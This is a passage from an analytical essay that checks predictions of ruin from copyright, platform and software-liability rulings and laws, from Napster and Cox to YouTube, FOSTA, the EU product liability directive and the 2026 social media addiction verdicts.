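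Von Lohmann was therefore saying, in effect, that legislation had protected many of these companies from liability in advance. Their success shows that online innovation continued under the law as a whole, but not that they would have survived full liability for everything their users posted.

He was less convincing about file-sharing technology. Spotify opened in Europe in 2008, the year before he wrote, and, as Masnick points out, used peer-to-peer technology to deliver music. But Spotify had licenses from the record companies, as did Apple's iTunes Store, which opened in April 2003 and sold 10 billion downloads within seven years. Successful music services after Napster tended to get permission first, much as von Lohmann had predicted for technology companies in general. The Grokster ruling may not be the reason, because a company that copies and streams music itself would need a license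 even if the Supreme Court had ruled the other way.

The dates also fit Carrier's claim that the lawsuits delayed digital music, but they don't prove it. Spotify launched more than seven years after the Ninth Circuit ruled against Napster and did not reach the United States until 2011. One of Carrier's interviewees said his company had been "Spotify five years ago" before the lawsuits came. But streaming also needed fast connections, and it became far more useful once people had smartphones. Samuelson, reviewing the study for Jotwell, wrote that another interviewee went too far in saying that iTunes was the only innovation in digital music in the ten years after the ruling.

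Marks reports that digital music revenue in the United States grew from less than $200 million in 2003 to more than $4 billion in 2012. Online music therefore grew about twentyfold after Napster, its best-known company, lost in court. By 2012 digital music supplied almost 60 percent of the industry's revenue, which implies a total of about $7 billion. That is about half the total in 1999, the year Napster appeared, when the industry took in about $14.6 billion. The record companies' revenue fell even though they won the case, and these figures alone do not show whether a deal with Napster would have prevented the decline.

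File sharing kept growing. Techdirt's *Why The Supreme Court's 'Grokster' Decision Led To More, Not Less, P2P* (2011) quotes research by the legal scholar Rebecca Giblin, who found that more file-sharing programs were available in 2007 than ever before. Nearly ten million people were using file-sharing networks at any one time. She argued that volunteers could write the software cheaply and give it away, while the courts had assumed that it was expensive to build and that its makers wanted a profit. Volunteers could also easily avoid the kind of advertising and business plans that had lost Grokster its case. File sharing was already growing before 2005, so the ruling may not have caused the increase, but it did not prevent it. The ruling mostly hurt companies that tried to earn money from file sharing.

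### Cox and the companies that provide the connection

After failing to stop file sharing by suing software companies, the record companies turned to internet providers. They told a Virginia jury that Cox had received more than 163,000 infringement notices and had kept repeat infringers as customers to protect its revenue, according to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs*. The jury returned a billion-dollar verdict against Cox in December 2019. An appeals court later ordered a new trial on damages. It upheld the finding of contributory infringement but rejected vicarious liability because Cox charged a flat monthly fee whatever its customers did online.

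Cox said the retrial could cost it as much as $1.5 billion, according to Claims Journal's *Supreme Court Backs Cox in Fight Over Pirated Music* (2026). Cox also argued that providers would have to cut off whole households, hospitals and universities because a few people there had pirated music.

Cox stayed in business for the more than six years that the finding of liability stood. In May 2025, while the retrial was still pending, the cable company Charter agreed to buy Cox in a deal worth about $34.5 billion. Cox's own estimate of its maximum loss was about 4 percent of that price. Charter evidently did not expect the case to destroy Cox, although it may have been counting on a reversal. The case only partly tests the warnings, because no final award took effect.

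The Supreme Court reversed the finding that Cox was liable on March 25, 2026. All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought the majority should have left room for other kinds of liability, such as aiding and abetting. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), she warned that providers "no longer face any realistic probability of secondary liability" and so have little reason to meet the conditions of the safe harbor. Providers could then stop closing the accounts of repeat infringers.

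She expected harm from too little liability, which is the opposite of the usual warning. Her prediction is easier to check than most, because researchers could count how many providers drop their policies on repeat infringers. But the ruling is less than nine months old, so it is too soon to judge.

Even after this decision, a new service like Napster might well lose in court. Vicarious liability, one of the two grounds on which Napster lost in 2001, still applies. Record companies could also argue that the service was tailored to infringement.

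The table scores each warning at every level where the speaker made a prediction. The product category is internet access in the two rows about internet providers and file-sharing software in the others. The table omits Lessig's and von Lohmann's general warnings of a chill because they contained nothing that could be counted.

| Prediction | Firms | Product category | Wider industry |
|---|---|---|---|
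| Venture capital association: Grokster's defeat would devastate legitimate new products | None made | None made | Tested and wrong under the inducement rule; untested under the broader rules the studios wanted |
| Baker, for StreamCast: the ruling would hammer the technology industry | None made | None made | Tested and wrong |
| Cuban: only big corporations could afford to innovate | None made | None made | Tested and wrong: Twitter and Spotify began as startups |
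| Goldman: Grokster and StreamCast would fail, file sharing would continue and little else would change | Tested and borne out | Tested and borne out | Tested and borne out |
| Ochoa: a loss for Napster's investors would chill venture capital | None made | None made | Untested: the investors settled |
| Cox: liability would cost it up to $1.5 billion and force providers to cut off many innocent users | Untested: no final award took effect | Untested: the Supreme Court reversed | None made |
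| Sotomayor: without liability, providers would have little reason to follow the safe harbor's rules | None made | Untested: the ruling is too recent | None made |

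## What happened to search engines and sites that carry others' material?

A search engine has to copy web pages and pictures to index them, and a video site or social network carries whatever its users upload. Companies of both kinds have warned of ruin since at least 2002, usually during a lawsuit. In the United States, most of those warnings remain untested because the companies won. Better evidence comes from Europe, where a court and then a parliament decided against Google in 2014, and from a 2018 law in which Congress withdrew part of the legal protection it had given such companies.

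### Image search

The photographer Leslie Kelly sued Arriba Soft, later renamed Ditto.com, whose search engine had copied 35 of his photographs and displayed them as small, low-resolution thumbnails, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Kelly v. Arriba Soft Corp*. Clicking a thumbnail opened a new window with the full-size picture, which the browser loaded from Kelly's own website. On February 6, 2002, the Ninth Circuit held that the thumbnails were fair use but that displaying the full-size pictures this way, known as in-line linking, infringed Kelly's copyright.

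The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) thought the court's reasoning would cover every link on the web. Its lawyer Fred von Lohmann said this "would be a nightmare" and predicted a flurry of lawyers' letters that would discourage people from linking. By April, newspapers were reporting the fear too. Waldmeir (2002), in *A ruling that robs the public domain*, wrote that critics thought almost any link could become an infringement.

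The court withdrew its opinion and issued a new one in July 2003, which kept the ruling on thumbnails and left linking undecided. The feared rule on linking had lasted about 17 months, and a request for reconsideration was pending for much of that time. Nobody had been forced to remove a link under it. Google, which EFF named among the search engines using the same technique, kept using it. As with the Betamax, a court had found liability but had not imposed a remedy.

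Four years later, in February 2006, Judge Howard Matz of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California held in *Perfect 10 v. Google, Inc.* that Google's thumbnails probably infringed copyright, but that linking to the full-size pictures was probably lawful. Perfect 10, a publisher of nude photographs, had sued over thumbnails of pictures that other websites had copied without permission. Unlike Kelly, it had begun licensing small pictures for mobile phones, and phone users could save Google's thumbnails for free. Matz wrote that he was "reluctant" to impede internet technology, but he did not think precedent let him put its public value above the four fair use factors.

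Jonathan Band, a lawyer for seven technology groups, including the Home Recording Rights Coalition, which dated from the Betamax years, warned that if the ruling stood, "image search, in general, can be threatened". In E-Commerce Times' *Sides Line Up in Google-Perfect 10 Fight*, he said that every other search engine did what Google did. The possible damages give his warning some support. Perfect 10 had about 6,000 photographs. If each counted as a separate work, the minimum of $750 per work would have cost Google $4.5 million. Google could easily have paid that, but its index held billions of pictures, and other photographers could have sued too.

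The order covered only Perfect 10's own pictures and had little time to do damage, because it was in force for about three months at most. Matz had asked the two sides to propose its wording by March 8, 2006. He suspended it on June 15, as Judge Ikuta (2007) recounts in *Perfect 10, Inc. v. Amazon*. In May 2007 the Ninth Circuit held that Google's thumbnails were fair use.

### Google Books and YouTube

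Google also scanned library books without asking their copyright owners, and the Authors Guild and five publishers sued in the fall of 2005. According to eWeek's editorial *The Copyright Chaos of Google Print* (2005), which favored Google, the plaintiffs feared that readers would steal freely and authors would go unpaid, while Google's supporters warned that its defeat "could unravel the fabric of the Internet".

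Google won in October 2015, when the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that all four factors favored fair use. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2016. If Google had lost, it might have had to pay rather than shut the project down. In 2008 it had agreed to a $125 million settlement that would have let the project continue, but a judge rejected the settlement in 2011.

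After the 2015 ruling, the Authors Guild's *Second Circuit Leaves Authors High and Dry* (2015) predicted a "grave impact" on copyright incentives and literary heritage. Like Valenti's warning, this one was tested, because the scanning went ahead. Google had already been scanning for a decade, and Publishers Weekly's *The Copyright Battle Continues* (2016) noted that nobody had presented evidence of direct harm to the Guild's members at any point in the case. They lost the chance to sell licenses for online search, a market the courts doubted would ever amount to much. James Grimmelmann, a law professor who followed the case from the beginning, called it "pretty insignificant" for authors and for Google, which had probably lost a lot of money on the project.

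Scanning may even have helped sales. In *Digitization and the Market for Physical Works*, Nagaraj and Reimers (2023) studied a sample of 9,204 books from Harvard's library, where Google had scanned shelf by shelf over several years. They used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in a book's sales after scanning with the change for books Google had not scanned. Scanning raised print sales by 4.8 percent, and the gain came from less popular titles that readers could now discover by searching.

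This is only indirect evidence about the Guild's members, because the scanned books at Harvard were out of copyright and about half the increase came from new editions, which publishers could print without a license. It is still evidence against the idea that putting a book's text online must destroy its sales. AI developers now cite the search and book-scanning rulings in their own defense, and rights holders such as the Copyright Alliance object.

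The dispute over YouTube produced the starkest prediction by a defendant. Viacom, which owned MTV, Comedy Central and the Paramount film studio, sued Google in 2007 for $1 billion over what it said were 79,000 unauthorized videos. Google replied that the suit threatened the way hundreds of millions of people exchanged information. Google wrote in *Broadcast Yourself* (2010) that YouTube and similar sites "will cease to exist in their current form" if Viacom won.

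The words "in their current form" would have made this prediction hard to prove wrong, since almost any change to the site would satisfy it. Google could have paid the damages, as Viacom wanted less than Google had paid for YouTube. Google's stronger objection was to the rule, which it said would force every site to police all uploads and face "crushing liability" for mistakes. But YouTube was already doing much of the policing it described as fatal. According to the same post, its Content ID system scanned more than 100 years' worth of video every day and let copyright owners block a clip or earn money from it. Content ID could find only works that owners had registered with it, though, and a smaller site might not have been able to build anything like it.

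A trial judge ruled in 2010 that the safe harbor protected YouTube, and ruled the same way in April 2013 after an appeals court revived the case. Google and Viacom settled in March 2014, and no money reportedly changed hands, according to Managing IP's *Google and Viacom settle long-running copyright dispute over YouTube*. Google's prediction was therefore never tested.

Viacom had predicted the opposite, that YouTube's disregard for copyright threatened the economic basis of a major American industry. That prediction did not get a clean test either, because YouTube introduced Content ID while the case was pending. Tribbey and Gruenwedel (2014) reported in *Google, Viacom Settle $1B Copyright Infringement Lawsuit* that by the time of the settlement, Viacom's brands were regularly streaming on YouTube in return for marketing and advertising revenue.

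### The right to be forgotten

Google lost the case known as *Google Spain* in the European Union's highest court on May 13, 2014. The court held that people can ask a search engine to remove results from searches for their name. The search engine must comply if the information is inadequate, irrelevant, out of date or excessive, unless the public interest outweighs the request. The pages stay online, and other searches can still find them.

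Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, warned that the EU "right to be forgotten" ruling put the next generation of startups at risk and would strengthen censorship by repressive governments, according to IAPP's *Google Operationalizes Right To Be Forgotten*. The Committee to Protect Journalists headlined its own warning *EU 'right to be forgotten' ruling will corrupt history*.

Google opened a request form within about two weeks of the ruling. Google's *Requests to delist content under European privacy law* gives a total of about 1.7 million requests, covering 6.8 million web addresses, up to February 16, 2025. Google had removed about 3 million of the addresses, or 51 percent of those it had decided on.

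Google's workload was heaviest at the start, when it received almost 189,000 removal requests in the first seven months. It received 162,000 in the whole of 2015 and 177,000 in 2024. Requests can still rise sharply, as they did in Poland, from about 13,800 in 2024 to nearly 24,200 in 2025, according to Polskie Radio's *Surge in Polish requests to remove search results* (2026).

Having employees review each request is expensive, but Google has run its search engine throughout the EU for more than twelve years under the ruling. That does not refute Page, who was worried about smaller companies. A new search engine would presumably get few requests until many people used it, so the burden should grow with the business. But Page named no measure of harm to startups, and Europe had produced few rivals to Google even before 2014. His warning about governments has more support. Russia passed a broader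 law in 2015, which critics said lacked a general public-interest exception, although Russia was tightening its control of the internet anyway.

### Two laws that took protection away

In October 2014 Spain passed a law requiring news aggregators, which collect links and short extracts from many publishers, to pay for the extracts. Publishers could not waive the fee, even if they wanted the traffic. Google said its news service carried no advertising and could not continue on those terms. It closed Google News in Spain that December, two weeks before the law took effect, and reopened it in June 2022, after Spain had allowed publishers to negotiate individually.

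Google made its own prediction come true by leaving Spain. The company could have afforded a fee, but leaving was also a way to warn other governments against passing similar laws. Menéame, a Spanish site where users share links to news, stayed open.

The closure of Google News reduced news reading and hurt some of the publishers the law was meant to help. *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption* (Susan Athey, Markus Mobius and Jeno Pal, 2021) compared people who had used Google News with similar people who had not. After the closure, the former users read about 20 percent less news overall and viewed about 10 percent fewer pages on publishers' own sites. Small publishers lost most of this traffic, while traffic to large ones did not change significantly.

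In the United States, a 2018 law known as FOSTA removed Section 230's protection from some claims about sex trafficking and made it a crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. Opponents, including Eric Goldman, warned that sites would respond by giving up moderation or closing services.

Some sites did close services. Craigslist, the classified advertising site, took down its personal ads in March 2018, two days after the Senate passed FOSTA and before the president had signed it. It said it could not take the risk without endangering its other services. Pounced.org, a small volunteer-run dating site, shut down as well. Federal agents seized Backpage, the best-known target, under older laws a few days before the signing, so its closure is not evidence of FOSTA's effect.

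The prospect of liability was enough to end these services. The Government Accountability Office found that federal prosecutors had brought only one case under the new criminal provision by March 2021. Large social networks and dating companies kept operating. As with Napster, particular products disappeared while the wider industry continued, but Craigslist acted without having lost a case. A company can protect itself by dropping a risky service that is marginal to its business, even if the service helps people.

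Both of these laws are statutes, so predictions about court rulings don't strictly apply to them. A legislature can choose its targets and announce a starting date, whereas a ruling may apply to past conduct and leave its limits unclear for years. The two laws are still informative because each took effect on a known date, so we can compare companies before and after the change in what they had to pay or risk. US courts have so often ruled for online companies that few rulings against them allow the same comparison.

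### Recommendations

In February 2023 the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google*, its first case on the scope of Section 230. The family of Nohemi Gonzalez, a student whom Islamic State gunmen killed in Paris in 2015, argued that YouTube had recommended the group's videos and that Section 230 did not protect recommendations. Google warned that a loss would upend the internet, because sites sort nearly everything they display. It said sites would have to either remove anything questionable or stop moderating.

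In May 2023 the justices held in a companion case that a similar claim against Twitter failed under the anti-terrorism law itself, and they sent the Gonzalez case back without interpreting Section 230.

Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson died after TikTok recommended a video of a "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. In August 2024 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, held in *Anderson v. TikTok* that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech. Section 230 does not protect a platform's own speech, so the family's suit could continue.

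Platforms have kept recommending videos in those three states for more than two years since the decision. This counts against the prediction that they would have to stop once Section 230 protected them less. But the decision allowed a suit to proceed and did not award damages, so it gives little indication of the cost of losing many such cases. Platforms may also be expecting the Supreme Court to side with them, since the Fourth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion about Facebook's recommendations in February 2025. Juries have also returned verdicts over addictive design, on legal theories that avoid Section 230.

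### Did immunity build the industry?

Many of these warnings rest on the claim that American internet companies grew large because Section 230 protected them. Shapiro argues that the law let Airbnb, Amazon, Yelp and others host customers' reviews without huge legal risks, and that it helped startups most. The timing is consistent with this, since these companies grew large after the law passed. Review sites are a good example because businesses have an obvious reason to sue over bad reviews.

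Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described two criticisms of Section 230's immunity for users' posts in his March 2026 Senate testimony, *Testimony of Brad R. Carson*. Some critics accept the law's protection for good-faith moderation, which Congress passed in response to a ruling against the online service Prodigy. They think the broader immunity was unnecessary, because judges could have worked out suitable rules case by case. Other critics blame a 1997 appeals court decision, *Zeran v. America Online*, for extending the immunity to companies that knew about specific harmful posts. Under the older law, a distributor such as a bookseller could be liable for material it knew about.

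Section 230 has never covered copyright. YouTube grew enormous under the 1998 copyright safe harbor, so a large industry can evidently grow with only conditional protection from liability. The EU has had a similar rule for most kinds of illegal material since 2000, and American platforms operate there profitably, although few of the largest platforms began in Europe.

This evidence weakens the claim that the internet industry needed blanket immunity. It gives less support to the idea that ordinary case law would have been enough, because the copyright safe harbor and the European rule are both legislation. Judges might have taken many years to produce rules as clear, and small companies would have paid for much of the litigation. Liability after notice also encourages sites to delete whatever anyone complains about, because they can rarely tell whether an accusation in a review is true.

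The table omits the Authors Guild's warning about literary heritage, the claim that *Google Spain* would corrupt history, and Page's warning about startups, because none of them included anything that could be counted.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| EFF: the 2002 ruling would chill linking across the web | Untested: the court withdrew the ruling before imposing a remedy |
| Band: the 2006 ruling threatened image search in general | Untested: the judge soon suspended a narrow order, and Google won on appeal |
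| Google's supporters: a defeat over book scanning could unravel the internet | Untested: Google won |
| Google's opponents, as eWeek described them: authors would go unpaid if scanning continued | Tested and wrong |
| Google: YouTube would cease to exist in its current form if Viacom won | Untested: a judge ruled for YouTube without a trial, and the case settled |
| Viacom: YouTube's infringement threatened a major industry | Untested: YouTube adopted Content ID during the case |
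| Google: its Spanish news service could not continue under the 2014 law | Tested and borne out for the product, by Google's own choice |
| Goldman and others: FOSTA would lead sites to close services | Tested and borne out for some products and small firms |
| Google: losing *Gonzalez* would upend the internet | Untested: the Supreme Court avoided the question |
| The same warning, applied to *Anderson* | Wrong so far about recommendations in three states; untested on damages |

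## What has liability for defective software done to software makers?

No American statute gives software makers a general exemption from liability for defects, such as an accounting package that adds up wrongly or a security tool that crashes computers. Section 230 and the copyright safe harbor protect companies from lawsuits over what other people post, and Congress designed neither for programs that fail by themselves. Yet software makers have rarely paid for defects, so the old warning that liability would ruin the industry has mostly gone untested. That may be changing. From December 9, 2026, software makers in the European Union face strict liability for some kinds of harm, and in March 2026 a Los Angeles jury held Meta and Google liable for the way they designed their apps.

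### Why American software makers rarely pay

Strict liability applies to products, and courts were long unsure whether software is one. A company that writes a program for one client is more like an architect than a manufacturer, and architects and others who sell services are normally liable only for negligence. Software also resembles information. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit refused to hold the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia strictly liable after two readers relied on the book, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The court reasoned that product liability law covers physical things and not the ideas in a book, but it also suggested that software that fails to do its job might count as a product.

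The economic loss rule blocked many more claims. It generally prevents a buyer who has lost only money because a product failed from suing the maker in tort, leaving the buyer to rely on the contract. A driver injured by faulty brake software can bring a tort claim, but a business that loses $1 million because of faulty payroll software must look to its contract with the seller. Most software failures waste time and money without injuring anyone, so the rule removes most of the tort claims customers might bring.

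Customers usually recover very little under the contract, because software licenses disclaim responsibility for errors or limit it to a small sum. The building contractor M.A. Mortenson used a program from Timberline Software to prepare a bid, and a bug made the bid $1.95 million too low. In 2000 the Washington State Supreme Court enforced the program's license, which limited the contractor's remedy to the price of the software. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines estimated its losses at $500 million, and CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract capped the company's liability at a few million.

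Software inside dangerous machines gets less protection from liability, because an injured person can sue the maker of the machine. In 2013 an Oklahoma jury awarded $3 million against Toyota over a fatal crash that the plaintiffs blamed on the software controlling the throttle. Toyota settled before the jury could set punitive damages, then negotiated settlements in hundreds of similar cases. Carmakers went on adding software to their cars. Companies can evidently build software under product liability, at least when they sell an expensive product and spend years testing it, which the maker of a free app can't do.

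### The Y2K Act and the argument over security

The industry's fear of lawsuits peaked just before 2000. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year and might read 2000 as 1900. Some forecasts put the total cost of the resulting lawsuits as high as $1 trillion, and business groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, asked Congress for protection. A few suits had already begun. Produce Palace, a grocery store in Michigan, sued the supplier of its cash registers in 1997 because they could not handle credit cards that expired in 2000. The case settled for $250,000.

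Congress passed the Y2K Act in July 1999. Anyone planning to sue had to give notice first and could have to wait 90 days while the company tried to fix the problem. Most defendants owed only their own share of the damage, and small companies faced a cap on punitive damages. The Act also wrote the economic loss rule into federal law for these cases, but it did not apply to personal injury claims.

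The new year brought few serious failures, and the wave of lawsuits never came. Congress had reduced the threat of liability, but the industry might not have needed that help, because companies had already spent enormous sums on repairs. Fear of being sued may have been one reason they finished in time, in which case the threat did some good before Congress acted.

The debate then moved to security. In 2001 the Code Red and Nimda worms spread through flaws in Microsoft's software, and the next year a National Research Council panel suggested that lawmakers consider making software vendors more liable for security breaches. Security experts such as Bruce Schneier argued that vendors decide how much to spend on preventing flaws while their customers bear most of the cost of an attack. Opponents replied that nobody can write complex software without bugs, that criminals cause the damage, and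 that small firms and volunteers could not afford the risk. In March 2023 the White House proposed a law that would hold vendors liable for failing to take reasonable precautions, with a safe harbor for those who followed good practice. Congress has not passed such a law, so the opponents' prediction remains untested in the United States.

### The European directive

Europe's previous product liability rules, from 1985, left it unclear whether software was a product. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes clear that software is a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and that the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a business, as well as information, such as the contents of an e-book.

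Liability is strict. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public can reasonably expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider how people could foreseeably use the product, whether it meets the relevant cybersecurity requirements, and how any ability to keep learning affects it. A company that designs a product capable of unexpected behavior remains liable for harm caused by that behavior. A company is also liable for defects that appear after the sale, as long as it can still send updates, and a missing security update can be a defect.

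Suppose an update to a heating app shuts down a family's boiler in January, and the pipes freeze and flood the house. The family must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

- Once the family has shown that its claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the app was defective.
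- The court also presumes a defect if the app obviously malfunctioned in normal use or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- After the family has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite the disclosure, the family need only show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely.

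The developer can rebut each presumption. In most countries it can also escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. Finland's draft law does not allow this defense (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*).

A license like Timberline's would not protect a developer from a claim under these rules, because a contract cannot limit a company's liability to an injured person. National law cannot cap that liability either. But the directive keeps something close to the economic loss rule. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of data that they don't use for work. The directive does not cover purely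 financial losses, so Mortenson could not have recovered the money it lost on its bid, and Delta could not have recovered the cost of its canceled flights. If European software makers thrive under the directive, that will not show that they could survive paying for all the business losses their bugs cause.

#### Warnings and a withdrawn law

When the European Commission proposed the directive in September 2022, technology trade groups objected to including stand-alone software, warning that strict liability would discourage developers, especially small ones. More recently, the German chambers of commerce (DIHK) predicted in a notice, *Product liability extended*, that people would become more willing to sue. Freeman and her colleagues, who advise companies at the law firm Covington & Burling, also expect more claims. Law firms gain from worried clients, but anyone will be able to check this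 prediction by counting claims.

The Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, at the same time. It would have helped people suing over harm from AI under national negligence rules, mainly by making it easier to prove what caused the harm. That could have mattered for losses the product directive doesn't cover, such as discrimination by hiring software. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Predictions about its effects are therefore untested.

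In October 2026, members of the European Parliament were still arguing about the withdrawal of the proposed AI liability law. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." Arba Kokalari, a center-right member, answered that the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems directly, already gives Europe a full set of rules. But the AI Act mostly covers what companies must do before any harm occurs. It gives an injured person no general right to compensation, so it is a weak reason to think a liability law would be redundant.

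#### Who has adopted the rules, and what to measure

Each member state has to write the directive into its own law by December 9, 2026, and the new rules cover products that companies put on the market from that day. Coverage would originally have started a day later, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved the date. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken only early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

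Germany's parliament adopted its new product liability law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a press release from the governing coalition. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline. Januschewsky, a small developer about to release an app for testing, thinks the new liability matters more to small firms that build software than the AI Act does.

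A directive does not by itself let one private party sue another, so injured people in countries that are late to put it into national law will generally have to wait. Researchers could use these delays for a difference-in-differences study, comparing the number of claims, the price of insurance and the speed of security updates in early and late countries before and after each law takes effect. This would work less well for investment, because a Spanish developer that sells its app in Germany faces the German rules too.

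Governments will have to publish final judgments from their higher courts, and the Commission must set up a public database of them. By December 2030 the Commission must also report on the directive's costs and benefits and on whether companies can still buy product liability insurance. Insurance matters because insurers must price the risk, and a small developer who can't get cover may give up without ever being sued. Researchers could also count the new apps that small firms release in Europe and elsewhere, and the companies that withdraw products from Europe citing liability.

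The effects of the new rules will be hard to measure. Software already on sale stays under the old rules until a major update makes it legally a new product, so any effect may build up slowly. Most of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with digital components, will also start to apply in December 2027. If European software becomes safer or more expensive in 2028, researchers will struggle to tell which law caused the change.

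### The American design cases

American plaintiffs have meanwhile found a way to treat apps as products. In 2017 three young men died in Wisconsin when their car ran off the road at about 113 miles per hour. One of them had been using Snapchat's Speed Filter, which displayed a user's speed over a photo or video. Their parents sued Snap, the app's owner, arguing that the filter encouraged reckless driving because many users believed Snapchat would reward them for passing 100 miles per hour.

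In May 2021 the Ninth Circuit held in *Lemmon v. Snap* that Section 230 did not block the parents' claim that Snap had designed an unsafe product. The parents did not seek to hold Snap responsible for publishing anyone's message, and Snap could have met its duty to make a safer product without changing what users posted. Snap removed the filter the following month. Like Craigslist after FOSTA, it gave up a minor feature before any court had ordered it to pay, and its business continued.

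Lawyers used the same approach in a much larger group of lawsuits about addiction. The first of them to reach a jury in Los Angeles concerned a 20-year-old woman, known as KGM or Kaley, who started using YouTube at age six. According to her, she was hooked on social media apps from childhood, and her mental health suffered as a result. Her lawyers blamed design features such as endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. The judge told jurors to ignore the content of the posts and videos she saw, because Section 230 protects the companies from liability for it.

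On March 25, 2026, the jury found Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent. According to *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026), the jurors decided that both companies knew or should have known their services were dangerous for minors and failed to warn adequately of the danger, and that this was a substantial factor in the woman's harm. Ten of twelve jurors consistently sided with her, one more than the law required. They awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70 percent and Google for 30 percent. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

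Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) describes the verdict as the first in which a jury found that social media apps should be treated as defective products. But the jury found negligence, so the case does not show what strict liability would do to such companies. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million under a state consumer protection law for misleading consumers about the safety of its apps.

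#### How much the verdict threatens the companies

Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University, compared the case to the tobacco lawsuits and said such a verdict "opens the floodgates for so many more". Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield* (2026), a commentary by a technology lawyer and a privacy consultant, calls the implications for the AI economy "immediate and existential". Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* also warns AI companies that new kinds of claim can quickly become "existential litigation". Both pieces come from people who sell advice on legal risk. Meta and Google did not predict ruin in their statements after the verdict. Meta said no single app could explain a teenager's mental health, and Google said YouTube was a streaming platform, not a social media site.

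Meta could probably cope with verdicts of the size seen so far. About 2,000 related lawsuits were pending at the time of the verdict. If Meta lost them all and owed the same $4.2 million in each, the total would be $8.4 billion, or about 13 percent of its $62.4 billion profit in 2024. This is only a rough estimate, since some of the plaintiffs are school districts that may seek far more than an individual would, and other juries may award more. Smaller companies are more exposed. Snap lost about $700 million in 2024, so a long series of similar verdicts could seriously damage it.

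The trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused on June 9 to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. According to Boies Schiller Flexner, she found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the woman regardless of the content she saw there. Kuhl also rejected Meta's argument that the First Amendment barred the claim. She wrote that the Supreme Court case Meta relied on dealt with companies' decisions about content, not harm from design features. Meta and Google filed notices of appeal in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Meta expects the appeals court to hold that the plaintiffs' theory improperly gets around Section 230.

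Instagram and YouTube are still running more than eight months after the verdict. The jury awarded only money, so the verdict did not require either company to redesign anything. New Mexico's attorney general planned to ask for changes to Meta's apps in the second phase of his case, which would test the warnings better. The companies' share prices and investment are poor measures of the Los Angeles verdict's effect. The $6 million award is tiny compared with the companies' value, and Meta had told investors in January that its capital investments in 2026 would be at least $115 billion, largely for AI. A change in that spending would probably have little to do with one woman's lawsuit.

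### Did software thrive because it was exempt?

The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025) argues that innovative technologies very often have limited exposure to liability. Its examples are Covid vaccines, rocket launches, social media and, most importantly, software. It warns that tort liability could bring software's dynamism "to a dramatic halt".

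The examples used to support this argument are selective. A fair test would also include products that succeeded without an exemption, such as cars and mobile phones, and exempt technologies that failed. Software had other advantages too. It costs almost nothing to copy, and computers kept getting faster and cheaper, so it would probably have grown quickly under many different liability rules.

The argument is stronger for small developers. One programmer can give a free app to a million people, and a single bad update can harm many of them on the same day. The programmer's liability could then far exceed what the app has earned. A small ladder maker doesn't have this problem, because each ladder it sells brings in money toward the cost of claims.

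Pfeiffer (2023), a policy fellow at Rutgers University, argues the opposite in *First, Do No Harm*. He says developers have little reason to spend money on preventing harm when other people bear the losses, so they wait for complaints. Liability, he argues, would make developers and their insurers deal with the risks before release. But he also expects it to slow the development of some products and cause companies to abandon others midway.

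He also points out that over the previous 15 years developers learned to build security in from the start. This partly undermines his case, because they did so while mostly free of liability. Microsoft, for example, halted work on Windows in early 2002 to train its programmers in security, after worms had embarrassed the company and angered its customers. Commercial pressure can evidently improve security without lawsuits, but in Microsoft's case it did so only after the worms had done a great deal of damage, and other people bore most of the cost.

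Both sides could be right, since freedom from liability may have helped small software firms grow and also left their customers with less secure products. The American record cannot show how large either effect was, because nearly all American software makers had the same freedom and there is no obvious group to compare them with.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
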